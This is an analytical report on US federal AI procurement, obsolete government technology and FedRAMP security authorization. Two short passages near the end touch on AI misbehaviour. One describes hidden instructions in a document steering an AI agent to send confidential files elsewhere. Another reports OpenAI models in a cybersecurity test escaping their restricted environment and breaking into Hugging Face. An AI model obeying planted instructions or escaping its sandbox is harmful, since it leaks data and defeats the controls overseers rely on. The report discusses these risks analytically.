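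Suppliers must give agencies the access and time they need for independent evaluation. An agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but must watch the tests closely and demand detailed results that others can check or reproduce, if practicable. Contracts must describe the supplier's own testing and cannot stop an agency from sharing the results internally. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish the results.

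The memorandum does not cover AI that contractors use incidentally in their own work, or ordinary commercial software with minor AI features, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

Other terms concern political neutrality. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and free of ideological bias. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers template wording to enforce this (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The wording requires suppliers to document their compliance, but the accompanying guidance warns that how much information is available depends on how close the contractor is to the model's developer, so a reseller may have little to provide.

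M-25-22 does not cover national security systems, for which President Trump signed a separate memorandum in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on. These clauses address the danger that a hosted model could stop working in the middle of an operation. If the supplier needs permission for each material change, the military gains control over what it runs but may wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes.

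### The "any lawful use" clause

The most disputed term comes from the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy (2026). Most AI developers publish usage policies that forbid certain applications, but the strategy requires the military to use models free of policy limits on lawful military applications. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The wording was not public at first. Hegseth defended the requirement in a January speech, quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026): "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

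The main argument for the clause is that the Pentagon should decide how the military uses a model, because voters and Congress can hold it to account, at least in principle, and cannot do the same to a company's policy team. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a version of this argument when he objected to leaving the military's rules and policies to a private company. A second, practical argument is that usage policies differ between developers and can change during a contract, so a commander who switches models might find that a previously permitted task is now forbidden. A common term makes suppliers easier to exchange, which reduces lock-in.

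Critics reply that the law is a weak limit because much of it predates these models. According to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current law leaves loopholes, such as mass surveillance through commercially available data. Anthropic refused similar wording, and its dispute with the Pentagon followed. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that limits on use are ordinary in defence contracts, and that both sides thought the wording would make it illegal for a company to design its safety systems to refuse lawful requests. If they were right, the clause affects how the model behaves as well as what the contract permits.

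The documents that The Intercept obtained suggest that refusals were at least discussed. Two of them indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended agreement, so outsiders cannot check how those limits are enforced. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, though the set is incomplete.

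The Pentagon is right that elected governments should set military policy. The clause is harder to defend as a safety rule, because a use can be lawful even when the model is not good enough for it. Identifying targets, for example, may be legal, but a particular model may fail at it too often. A developer's usage policy is a crude way to warn of this, but if the clause overrides that policy, the military has to rely on its own testing.

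A company that accepts the clause for a model that summarises reports also accepts it for whatever it supplies later under the same contract, including far more capable models. Pentagon policy may also change in the meantime, since the June 2026 memorandum required the Pentagon to update its main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

Civilian buyers have backed away from similar wording. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes the first draft of GSA's clause, which included an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from this in its June version. Industry had objected to the first draft, which suggests that suppliers have some bargaining power when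 they act together.

### Whether speed costs control

Supporters of the reforms blame the old process for the government's slow adoption of AI. When the White House (2025) announced the new buying rules, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, criticized "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Reformers think an agency can have both speed and control if it buys outcomes. The contract sets a standard for the result, such as the share of claims a system must sort correctly, and the supplier may change the model as long as the system still meets that standard. The agency then doesn't need to predict which model will be best in two years.

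This works only if the agency can specify the result and measure it. All five agencies told GAO that they had trouble choosing test methods and limited access to technical experts. Staff on a VA project to speed up benefits claims struggled even to write criteria for choosing a supplier. If an agency lacks these skills, the supplier in an outcome-based contract ends up judging its own success. Maven's managers learned to write measurable terms only after earlier contracts had gone badly, and they had a team of computer scientists and testers to help.

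Critics say the fast routes make deals harder for the public to see and weaken the government's position in them. The evidence for lost transparency is strong for other transaction agreements, since it took a lawsuit to reveal even redacted terms. It is weaker for schedule orders, where the terms are standard and GSA can improve them for everyone at once.

How a quick award affects an agency's bargaining power depends on whether the agency can switch vendors. Toh and Mullins report that the military has struggled to remove Anthropic's Claude from critical systems, even after the Pentagon decided to stop using it and signed deals with competitors. A quick award is less risky when the agency can move its data, run its own tests and end the contract cheaply, but it must secure these rights before staff depend on the product.

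Agencies could learn from one another's contracts, but none of the four whose AI purchases GAO examined required staff to record lessons from them. VA officials documented no lessons from the suicide-prevention tool they dropped, although the department had several other AI projects in the same field. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons, including which contract clauses worked.

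## Systems that were out of date on delivery

Long before language models existed, auditors were documenting government technology that was out of date on delivery, so AI buyers have older cases to learn from. Those cases went wrong for different reasons. Sometimes a part goes out of production or becomes too weak, although the system still does what the government ordered. Sometimes the agency's needs change, and it no longer wants what it ordered. And sometimes the agency and its contractor manage the work so badly that it would have failed even if technology had not changed. Many cases have more than one of these causes, and faster buying helps in only some cases.

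### Aircraft that outlived their computers

The Air Force began developing the F-22 fighter in 1986, and its designers settled the design of the avionics, or electronic systems, in 1991. Production began a decade later with the same design. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *F-22 avionics designers rely on obsolescent electronics, but plan for future upgrades* reports that managers kept the design stable through "bridge" buys, purchasing enough components to last until the next planned redesign. The main computer used a cluster of 35 Intel processors, each capable of about 30 million operations a second.

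FlightGlobal's *Avionics snags add to reliability problems* reports that Intel then told the Air Force it was phasing out the chip. The Air Force already knew the chip would be too weak to support planned ground-attack improvements beyond 2013. In March 2004 GAO reported that most of the planned improvements needed new processors and a new computer architecture, which would add to the cost of a ground-attack modernization that the Pentagon had already estimated at $11.7 billion. By then the Air Force had cut its planned purchase from 750 aircraft to 218 because it could not afford more.

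Part of the problem was the Air Force's decision, made only in 2002, to broaden the aircraft's ground-attack role. Faster development would have put the F-22 into service with newer chips, but a design that let engineers replace the processors cheaply would have helped more, because an aircraft that flies for decades will outlast any chip. The B-2 bomber, designed in the early 1980s, was also expensive to update. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Problem of Outdated Avionics*, newer avionics would have required rewritten flight-control software and new testing, and the expense affected how many bombers the Air Force bought. General Michael Ryan, then the service's chief of staff, said in 2000 that whenever the Air Force installed new avionics, industry was already two versions ahead.

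The Pentagon planned to replace the F-35's computers while the aircraft was still in production. The upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), combines new hardware and software. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, promised about 37 times the processing power of earlier versions, according to the aviation news site Aviation A2Z (*Pentagon Declares Most Advanced Fighter Jet in the World Critical Upgrade Unusable*, 2026). Block 4, a larger package that adds weapons, radar improvements and electronic warfare systems, depends on TR-3.

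The F-35's TR-3 upgrade was due in April 2023, but by September 2025, when GAO reviewed the programme, the date had slipped to 2026. The National Guard Association of the United States' *F-35 Fighter Program Faces Further Delays* reports that TR-3 was the main reason all 110 aircraft Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays* reports that the Block 4 upgrade was more than $6 billion over budget and at least five years late. The Pentagon also accepted jets with TR-3 hardware but no combat-ready software.

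The auditors wrote that after nearly 20 years of production the programme "continues to overpromise and underdeliver". They did not blame old technology for the problems. The Pentagon had chosen a sensible remedy for ageing computers, but the programme carried it out badly. Awarding the contract faster would not have made the software ready any sooner. The military accepted incomplete jets to save time, which left it with new computers that it could not fully use.

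### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In 2000, FBI agents often sent one another case information by fax because their email was unreliable. That November, Congress approved $379.8 million for Trilogy, a three-year project to replace the bureau's computers, networks and main investigative software. In June 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to build the software, a modern web interface for the old case system. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the bureau decided it needed a completely new, paperless system, the Virtual Case File.

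SAIC delivered the first version of its software for the FBI's Trilogy project in December 2003, on schedule, and the FBI rejected it because it did not work. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General describes the failure in *Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005). Engineers the FBI brought in the following month listed 37 basic design flaws. For example, a can of soda spilled on one server could also have disabled its backup directly underneath. The expected cost of the software had risen from $119.2 million to $170 million, and the FBI abandoned it in 2005.

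By late 2004, the FBI hoped to build a replacement for Virtual Case File mainly from off-the-shelf products that had not been available in 2001. In Nextgov's *Virtual Case File a virtual bust* (2005), an official said that the way the system had been developed made it virtually impossible to update, and that nobody could add electronic signatures to it. The newer products help explain why the FBI could salvage so little of the work, but not why the first version failed.

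The auditors mainly blamed management. The FBI had no firm design for years, and one project manager said Trilogy's scope had grown by about 80%. The contracts reimbursed the contractors' costs without requiring specific milestones or penalizing missed ones. Fifteen key technology managers, including five permanent or acting chief information officers, had worked on the project since November 2001. The FBI's mission did change after the September 11 attacks, but the auditors thought fully established requirements and firm deadlines would have reduced the effects.

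The FBI had tried to buy faster, planning to give agents 80% of what they needed immediately instead of 97% later. It used a GSA arrangement that limited the competition to 11 pre-approved companies, and chose contracts that it could sign before defining its requirements. Congress added $78 million to speed up the project. The computers and networks still arrived 22 months after the accelerated deadline, only slightly ahead of the original one. Testing an early working version of the case system with a few agents might have exposed its flaws before the FBI had spent most of the money.

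The auditors told the FBI to freeze its critical requirements before signing another contract, whereas OMB prefers AI buyers to leave the method open. Both can be right because the purchases differ. The FBI was paying for custom software, so each change in its requirements meant more work for SAIC. An agency that buys a commercial chatbot does not pay to rebuild the model, and describing the product too exactly does it more harm.

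### The JEDI cloud contract

Among the older cases, the best evidence for faster buying is the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon-wide cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon invited bids in July 2018, chose Microsoft in 2019 and cancelled the project on 6 July 2021, according to *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, published by the think tank CSIS.

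The Department of Defense announced JEDI's cancellation in *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract*, which states that the contract "no longer meets its needs". The department cited changed requirements, advances in the industry and its own better understanding of the cloud. Since 2018 it had started new efforts to connect forces across the services and to speed up its use of data and AI. It also now wanted clouds from several companies, whereas JEDI would have provided one. According to the Air Force Sustainment Center's *DOD Aims for New Enterprise-Wide Cloud by 2022*, John Sherman, the acting chief information officer, said JEDI had "a baseline now several years old".

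This was the department's own explanation, but the department also had another reason to cancel. Amazon had challenged the award to Microsoft, and a court had refused to dismiss the case two months before the cancellation, according to the law firm PilieroMazza's *DOD Cancels $10 Billion JEDI Contract, Takes New Direction on Cloud Procurement*. Changing needs and the prospect of more litigation probably both mattered. The lawsuit also caused part of the delay that made the requirements out of date.

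A quicker start would have given the military at least some of the cloud services it still lacked in 2021, but it would also have committed the whole department to one supplier shortly before officials concluded that they needed several. The replacement, a contract worth up to $9 billion for several suppliers, was also late. ITPro's *Pentagon delays awarding JWCC contract until December* reports that the award slipped from April to December 2022, more than four years after the first invitation to bid. Smaller awards to several companies in 2018 would probably have served the Pentagon better than one large award made quickly.

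### AI tools that agencies retired

The Department of Veterans Affairs marked 72 AI uses from its 2024 inventory as retired, according to Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). That number includes projects that stopped during development, so it is not a count of working tools that became obsolete. The reasons for retirement are easier to examine for the three retired systems in GAO's sample and for a fourth, the Air Force chatbot NIPRGPT. GAO's April 2026 list describes the chatbot as if it were still running, although the Air Force had closed it more than three months earlier.

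| System | Use | Retired | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA's SoKat, which looked for signs of suicidal thinking | Never entered production | January 2023 | Too little improvement for the extra cost |
| FEMA's planning assistant | Pilot, with first results in October 2024 | By February 2026 | None given to GAO |
| FEMA's damage-assessment model | From 2022 | By February 2026 | None given to GAO |
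| NIPRGPT | From June 2024 | 31 December 2025 | New Pentagon platform and end of contract |

Only NIPRGPT clearly gave way to newer technology. Staff could use the system, named after the military's unclassified network, NIPRNet, to draft text and ask questions about documents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* described it from the beginning as an "experimental bridge" while officials explored industry's products. GAO found that to get it quickly, the Air Force worked with the Wright Brothers Institute under a partnership intermediary agreement, an arrangement outside the FAR that the Air Force used to speed up technology transfer.

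The chatbot NIPRGPT had 80,000 users in its first three months and 700,000 by the time it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) states that it had an authority to operate, but the Army blocked it from Army networks in April 2025.

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its whole workforce that initially offered Google's Gemini. The Air Force had planned to close its own generative AI platform, NIPRGPT, in 2026, but now gave users three weeks to leave. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that NIPRGPT had no export tool, that chat histories would become unavailable and that uploaded files would not transfer automatically. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System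 Options*, reports that GenAI.mil later added models from two more suppliers. The Department of the Air Force has since adopted GenAI.mil as its standard platform, according to MeriTalk.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, a spokesperson called NIPRGPT a "pathfinder" and credited it with informing the Pentagon's wider strategy. By that account, it did its job, and commercial products were always meant to replace it. Buying those products faster would have ended the need for NIPRGPT sooner, but it would not have helped the people who had three weeks to save their work. They needed a slower handover or an export tool.

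A change of policy may matter more for FEMA's planning assistant than newer models do. Local governments need an approved hazard mitigation plan, which sets out how they will reduce damage from future disasters, to qualify for certain federal grants. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* names two such grant programmes, which together allocated more than $3 billion in fiscal year 2023. In April 2025, FEMA ended one of them, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, and cancelled all its applications from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 (FEMA, 2025). Communities still need plans to qualify for the other programme, but they have one less reason to write them.

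The pilot's results were also weak. FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* reports that when the Department of Homeland Security declared its first generative AI pilots successful in October 2024, FEMA's main finding was that users needed to understand AI better before it could fit into existing work. Either the policy change or the weak results could explain the retirement. Faster contracting is unlikely to solve the problem, since FEMA had already used the faster route.

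The damage-assessment model, which confused types of dwelling, had been in use since 2022, according to the OECD's *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*. In answers published by the NAPSG Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports emergency mapping, FEMA said in June 2026 that it still carries out geospatial damage assessments when a state is likely to request a disaster declaration, or whenever a region, state or local government asks. FEMA may have stopped using the model, changed how it works or reclassified it. The model's poor accuracy is a plausible reason for any of these changes, but no official has confirmed it.

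The Department of Homeland Security's inventories show how little agencies explain about the AI tools they drop. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the department listed four more tools as retired and deleted another entry without giving a reason. One retired tool had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. Another screened job applicants' résumés and had been in use only since January. Valerie Wirtschafter, an AI researcher at the Brookings Institution, could only guess that the scoring tool had not helped as intended.

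Three of the four retired tools were high-impact, and OMB had told agencies to stop using any high-impact AI that lacked the required safeguards by 3 April. Safety rules may have prompted some of the retirements, which would suggest that oversight is working. Without stated reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a tool failed a safety check or staff had stopped using it, and other agencies cannot know whether to avoid buying the same tool.

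### Why a late AI model is different

An F-22 with computers designed in 1991 still flies, and the Air Force could stockpile the chips needed to maintain it. When a model runs in its supplier's data centre, the agency using it cannot keep a copy, and the supplier may withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own platforms.

Unlike an old aircraft, an old model also competes with free public alternatives. Office staff can compare an approved chatbot with a public one within minutes. If the approved tool is much worse, some will ignore it, and others may paste government information into the public one. An expert interviewed by Air & Space Forces Magazine described the use of official defence applications as one step towards preventing such losses of information. A tool can therefore meet every term of its contract and still fail because staff can use a better one outside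 work. NIPRGPT attracted 700,000 users despite public alternatives, so an official tool can still draw people, at least when it arrives early.

An outdated model is often cheaper to replace than outdated hardware. New processors for the F-22 required a new computer architecture, whereas an agency that buys hosted models can sometimes switch by sending its requests to a different one. GenAI.mil added suppliers within months of its launch. The difficulty is that staff have built up saved conversations, instructions and working habits around the old model, and that the tests showing it was good enough for the job have to be repeated for the new one. NIPRGPT's users, for example, had to move their work by hand.

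The chips in a military vehicle limit which AI models it can run, and the Army expects to use its vehicles for many years. If a better targeting model for the XM30 needs more computing power than the vehicle carries, the Army cannot use the model until it replaces the hardware. Buying software faster would shorten only part of that wait, so the Army needs to leave room for new processors in the vehicle's design before it chooses a model.

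## How security authorization works and how long it takes

The Army could block NIPRGPT even though the chatbot had an authority to operate, because each part of the US government decides for itself which security risks to accept. Before FedRAMP began in 2011, agencies reviewed the same cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted federal requirements differently. FedRAMP lets them share one security review. It currently has two routes to approval, an older one that relies on long documents and a faster one, FedRAMP 20x, that GSA announced in March 2025.

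### The older route

Officials call the older route Rev5, after the fifth revision of the federal catalogue of security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as encrypting stored data or closing a departing employee's account.

The supplier first works out how much harm a security failure could do. According to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have limited effects at the Low impact level and serious effects at Moderate. At High, the usual level for police, health and emergency systems, the effects could be severe or catastrophic. The level determines the baseline, or minimum set of controls: 156 at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. About three-quarters of the authorizations that the 24 largest agencies were using in April 2023 were at Moderate.

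Next the supplier needs a sponsor, an agency that wants the product enough to be the first to review it. Suppliers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find, and agencies said they lacked the money and staff for the work. Suppliers could once go through a board of chief information officers from three departments instead, but the board closed before FedRAMP had a replacement ready.

The supplier then writes a system security plan, which describes how it meets each control. It hires an accredited outside assessor to test the service and report the results, then lists the weaknesses found, with dates for fixing them. The sponsor's staff review this package, and a senior official grants an ATO. FedRAMP's reviewers check the package last and add the service to the Marketplace, the public list that other agencies consult. After that, the supplier scans for vulnerabilities every month, and an assessor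 returns each year.

FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged in a review of its own performance that by late 2024 the wait for its final approval alone exceeded a year and sometimes approached two. Nearly 90 services were waiting. A new supplier that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two or three years. At the recent pace, a developer could release 10 to 14 numbered models in that time.

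The costs are much less certain. Eight suppliers gave GAO estimates from $300,000 to $3.7 million per authorization, but they counted different things. One reported $367,000 for the assessor alone, while a small company reported $3 million that included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Sponsoring agencies estimated their own costs at $12,000 to $706,000, though the Department of Labor did not track its costs.

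The older route's requirements also pushed suppliers into building separate government editions, which FedRAMP now describes as less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial versions. Nearly every service FedRAMP authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was one of these editions. For AI this can add a second delay, because the supplier has to bring each new model over to the government edition.

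### How the approvals stack up

Even after FedRAMP approves a product, an official in each agency that wants to use it must grant an ATO for the agency's own system. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government mistook FedRAMP's approval for a blanket acceptance of risk on behalf of every agency. The cloud service is only one part of the agency's system. For a chatbot, the system also includes how staff sign in, the files they can connect and the settings the agency chooses. The official can rely on FedRAMP's package for the supplier's side and concentrate on the rest. Agencies granted 350 ATOs of this kind in fiscal 2025.

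The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's network infrastructure, also grants provisional authorizations at four impact levels of its own. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to protect. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information, including that in national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Top Secret systems follow separate rules. The four levels do not correspond exactly to FedRAMP's, although a FedRAMP Moderate approval is normally enough for Level 2.

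| Approval | Who grants it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | FedRAMP, after an outside assessment | The supplier's cloud service, for any agency to reuse |
| Agency ATO | A senior official in the agency | The agency's own system, with its settings and connections |
| Pentagon provisional authorization | DISA | The cloud service, for data up to a stated level |
| Military ATO | An official in the armed service or command | The military system that uses the service |

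Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained FedRAMP High and Pentagon Level 4 and 5 authorization together in May 2025, as part of Amazon's government cloud. An agency building an application on it still had to authorize the application. Some of these steps can overlap, but FedRAMP's published times don't include any time an agency adds afterwards.

### How FedRAMP 20x works

FedRAMP 20x replaces much of the written documentation with measurement. A supplier shows that it achieves a shorter list of results, called key security indicators. One is that users sign in by a method that attackers cannot easily intercept or imitate. On the older route, the supplier describes its sign-in system in the security plan, and an assessor reviews a sample of the evidence once a year. Under 20x, the supplier can write a program that checks every account daily and reports the result in a form an agency's software can read.

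In the first pilot, which FedRAMP opened to suppliers in May 2025, a company marked each indicator true, false or partly met and attached evidence. An outside assessor, still under contract to the supplier, verified the claims. FedRAMP's reviewers then questioned the company and the assessor together and ran tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an imagined incident. Successful services received a Low authorization for 12 months, during which the company had to correct any indicators that were false or only partly met.

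Companies do not need to find a sponsor for a 20x service, because FedRAMP itself sponsors all of them. This removes perhaps the worst obstacle for small companies. It also means the first review no longer involves an agency that knows what it wants the product for.

In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its approval from "authorization" to "certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate (ATO), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Four classes replaced the three impact levels. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D correspond roughly to Low, Moderate and High. Elevate Consult, a compliance consultancy, notes that a class reflects the scope and depth of the assessment material, not the overall quality of the security.

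FedRAMP did all this with less money and fewer staff. In January 2025 the government halved the program's $22 million budget, and its staff fell from 80 to 28, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported a $10 million allocation for fiscal 2026. In September 2025 FedRAMP called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk, and by May 2026 it was recruiting security engineers again.

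### The record so far

FedRAMP granted 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025, after a little more than 350 in its first 13 years. Of the 144, 131 came through the older route rather than 20x. FedRAMP cleared the queue by assigning nearly all its staff to it and narrowing the review. Reviewers had previously tried to eliminate risk themselves, but FedRAMP's board let them concentrate on whether agencies had the information to judge it. Final review time fell to less than 30 days.

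The figures for 20x itself are smaller. The pilot figures come from FedRAMP's *Timeline*, and the full certification figures come from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*.

| Stage | Dates | Submissions | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot (Low) | April to September 2025 | 26 | 12 initially |
| Second pilot (Moderate) | November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 | 8 initially |
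| Full certification | From August 2026 | Nearly 100 products in process | 7 in Class A and 1 in Class C by 3 November 2026 |

FedRAMP had not finished reviewing some of the 14 submissions it left unapproved in the first pilot. More companies applied than it expected, and it finished only 13 reviews before the pilot ended. The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 then stopped FedRAMP's meetings with suppliers for six weeks and delayed the second pilot.

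FedRAMP published its permanent rules for 20x, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, in June. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), submissions for Classes B and C opened on 31 August, and applications for new Rev5 certifications will close on 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. The AI search company Perplexity gained the first full Class C certification around the start of November, about nine weeks after submissions opened. That is much shorter than two years, but it leaves out the time Perplexity spent preparing its evidence. The reform itself took longer. FedRAMP counted more than 17 months between its announcement of 20x and the first full certification in any class. A developer at the recent pace would have released about seven numbered models in that time.

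No official figures show whether FedRAMP 20x is cheaper. The law requires FedRAMP to review the cost of outside assessments regularly, but suppliers pay assessors under private contracts that FedRAMP does not see. In January 2026 it proposed to collect the figures. Companies objected that the figures were proprietary, and some commenters warned that suppliers might falsify them. FedRAMP dropped the proposal a month later (*Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, 2026).

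### ChatGPT Enterprise, from the priority list to approval

On 12 August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize conversational AI. FedRAMP published its criteria six days later. A service had to suit routine use by federal workers, offer business features such as single sign-on, and keep each customer's data separate. It also had to be available through a GSA schedule and have either demand from at least five large agencies or the council's recommendation. The supplier had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance. GSA said 20x shortened authorization "from months to a few weeks", but conceded that FedRAMP's other projects would slow down.

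ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for organizations, was the first product on the list. FedRAMP added it on 2 September, with a plan to complete a Low authorization by early November. OpenAI's newest main model at the time was GPT-5, which was less than a month old. The government then shut down. ExecutiveGov reported that OpenAI was not among the three companies FedRAMP chose for the first Moderate group in December. OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorization on 27 April 2026, covering ChatGPT Enterprise and the interface programmers use to build OpenAI's models into other software.

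The process took almost eight months from the listing, compared with the two months in the criteria. The shutdown accounts for only about six weeks of the difference. An agency that accepted GSA's $1 first-year offer when it appeared in August 2025 but waited for this approval to use the product would have had just over three months of the $1 year left. Not every agency had to wait, because an agency can authorize a service itself while FedRAMP is still reviewing it. The Pentagon's decision to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil was also separate from this approval.

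By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 several times, and its announcement listed GPT-5.5 as immediately available to agencies. The approval came almost six months after the two-month target, but the product used OpenAI's current model when it was approved.

This happened because FedRAMP certifies a service, and OpenAI could change the model behind it during the review. Amazon's May 2025 approval, by contrast, named a specific version of Claude. OpenAI's arrangement is clearly better for users, but reviewers examining ChatGPT Enterprise in the autumn of 2025 could not have learned anything about GPT-5.5. OpenAI intends to add further features by notifying agencies of significant changes, under rules that make customers more responsible for noticing them.

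### What authorization does not examine

A FedRAMP review checks whether outsiders can read or tamper with an agency's data and whether the service will stay available, but not whether the model's answers are accurate. If a benefits clerk asks a certified chatbot about an eligibility rule and the chatbot invents one, no control has failed, because the clerk signed in correctly, the data stayed encrypted and the service stayed up. No control fails either when a model treats some applicants worse than others, gives dangerous instructions or is bad at the task.

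The criteria for the AI priority list covered access, data separation, demand and readiness, but did not mention accuracy or safety. When Perplexity announced its certification, it spoke of its commitment to putting accurate AI in people's hands. Its product may well be accurate, but the certification does not test for accuracy.

An AI model's behaviour can cause an ordinary security breach. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a document so that an AI agent that reads it sends confidential files to the wrong place. A security review can limit the damage by checking which files the agent can open and whether the supplier keeps good logs. It will not measure how often the model follows hidden instructions, a rate that may differ between models.

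In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded by defending short repair deadlines. FedRAMP expects suppliers to mitigate serious flaws within two to four days if attackers can reach them from the internet. These deadlines are a sensible defence against AI attackers, but FedRAMP is not responsible for how the models themselves behave, and OpenAI's certificate probably didn't cover its test environment either.

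An ATO does not close the gap either, unless the signing official asks for more than security evidence. OMB's rules on high-impact AI require other tests, but a different office may run them at a different time. FedRAMP's new vocabulary separates its approval from an ATO, but a busy manager could easily read "FedRAMP Certified" as a mark of general quality.

### Whether the faster route is weaker

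OpenAI wrote that 20x had not forced it to choose "between speed and rigor". FedRAMP similarly concluded from the first pilot that automated indicators could show a supplier's security in nearly real time and improve on yearly assessments and written narratives. This is plausible, because a supplier can let its security slip the week after an annual assessment, and a daily check would catch that sooner. FedRAMP also admits that suppliers mostly used the old lists of weaknesses and repair dates to leave the weaknesses unfixed for long periods.

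The slow route was not always rigorous either. In March 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on the review of GCC High, a suite of Microsoft cloud services that the Justice Department had authorized in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers spent years asking Microsoft for diagrams showing how it encrypted data moving between servers. They devoted 480 hours and 18 technical sessions to the question, never got the detail they wanted, and ended the review in October 2023. A new team resumed it the following year, examined only two of the suite's many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, largely because several agencies already depended on it, and attached a warning to customers.

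Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and had since met the approval's conditions. Its representative blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams. GSA did not answer questions about the case. The case shows that a review can last almost five years and still end in approval without the answers that reviewers thought essential. The approval came three months before 20x was announced, so it is not evidence against the new route.

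The pilots also produced some worrying signs. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* described submissions as ranging from extremely good to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP acknowledged that assessors in the second pilot liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply to test and how much of each service to cover. Without a shared answer, two suppliers can hold the same class of certificate after very different amounts of testing. The 2026 rules give suppliers still more discretion. According to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, suppliers are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods. A good company can use that freedom to do better than the old checklist, but a careless one has more room to do poor work, and it pays the assessor who must object.

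GSA told ProPublica that this arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. But a former reviewer said that two firms that assessed GCC High had privately told FedRAMP they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. One of them, Kratos, says it would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet.

GSA also said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies sufficient information to decide. A 2024 White House memorandum had described a more demanding role, in which an expert programme could analyse and validate suppliers' claims. GSA's position is consistent with the law's reliance on agency ATOs, but its practical weakness is that many agencies use FedRAMP because they lack the staff to investigate for themselves. FedRAMP has a team of only about two dozen,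 so FedRAMP and the agencies may each assume that the other has looked closely.

On current evidence, 20x is faster and probably strengthens monitoring after approval, but there is not yet proof that its initial review is as thorough. The largest group of applicants in the first pilot sold compliance software, so many early applicants were unusually well prepared. FedRAMP has not yet certified anything in Class D through 20x or tried the method on a sprawling older system like GCC High. AI chatbots from large developers are newer and simpler than GCC High, but agencies put far more varied information into them than into a compliance tool.

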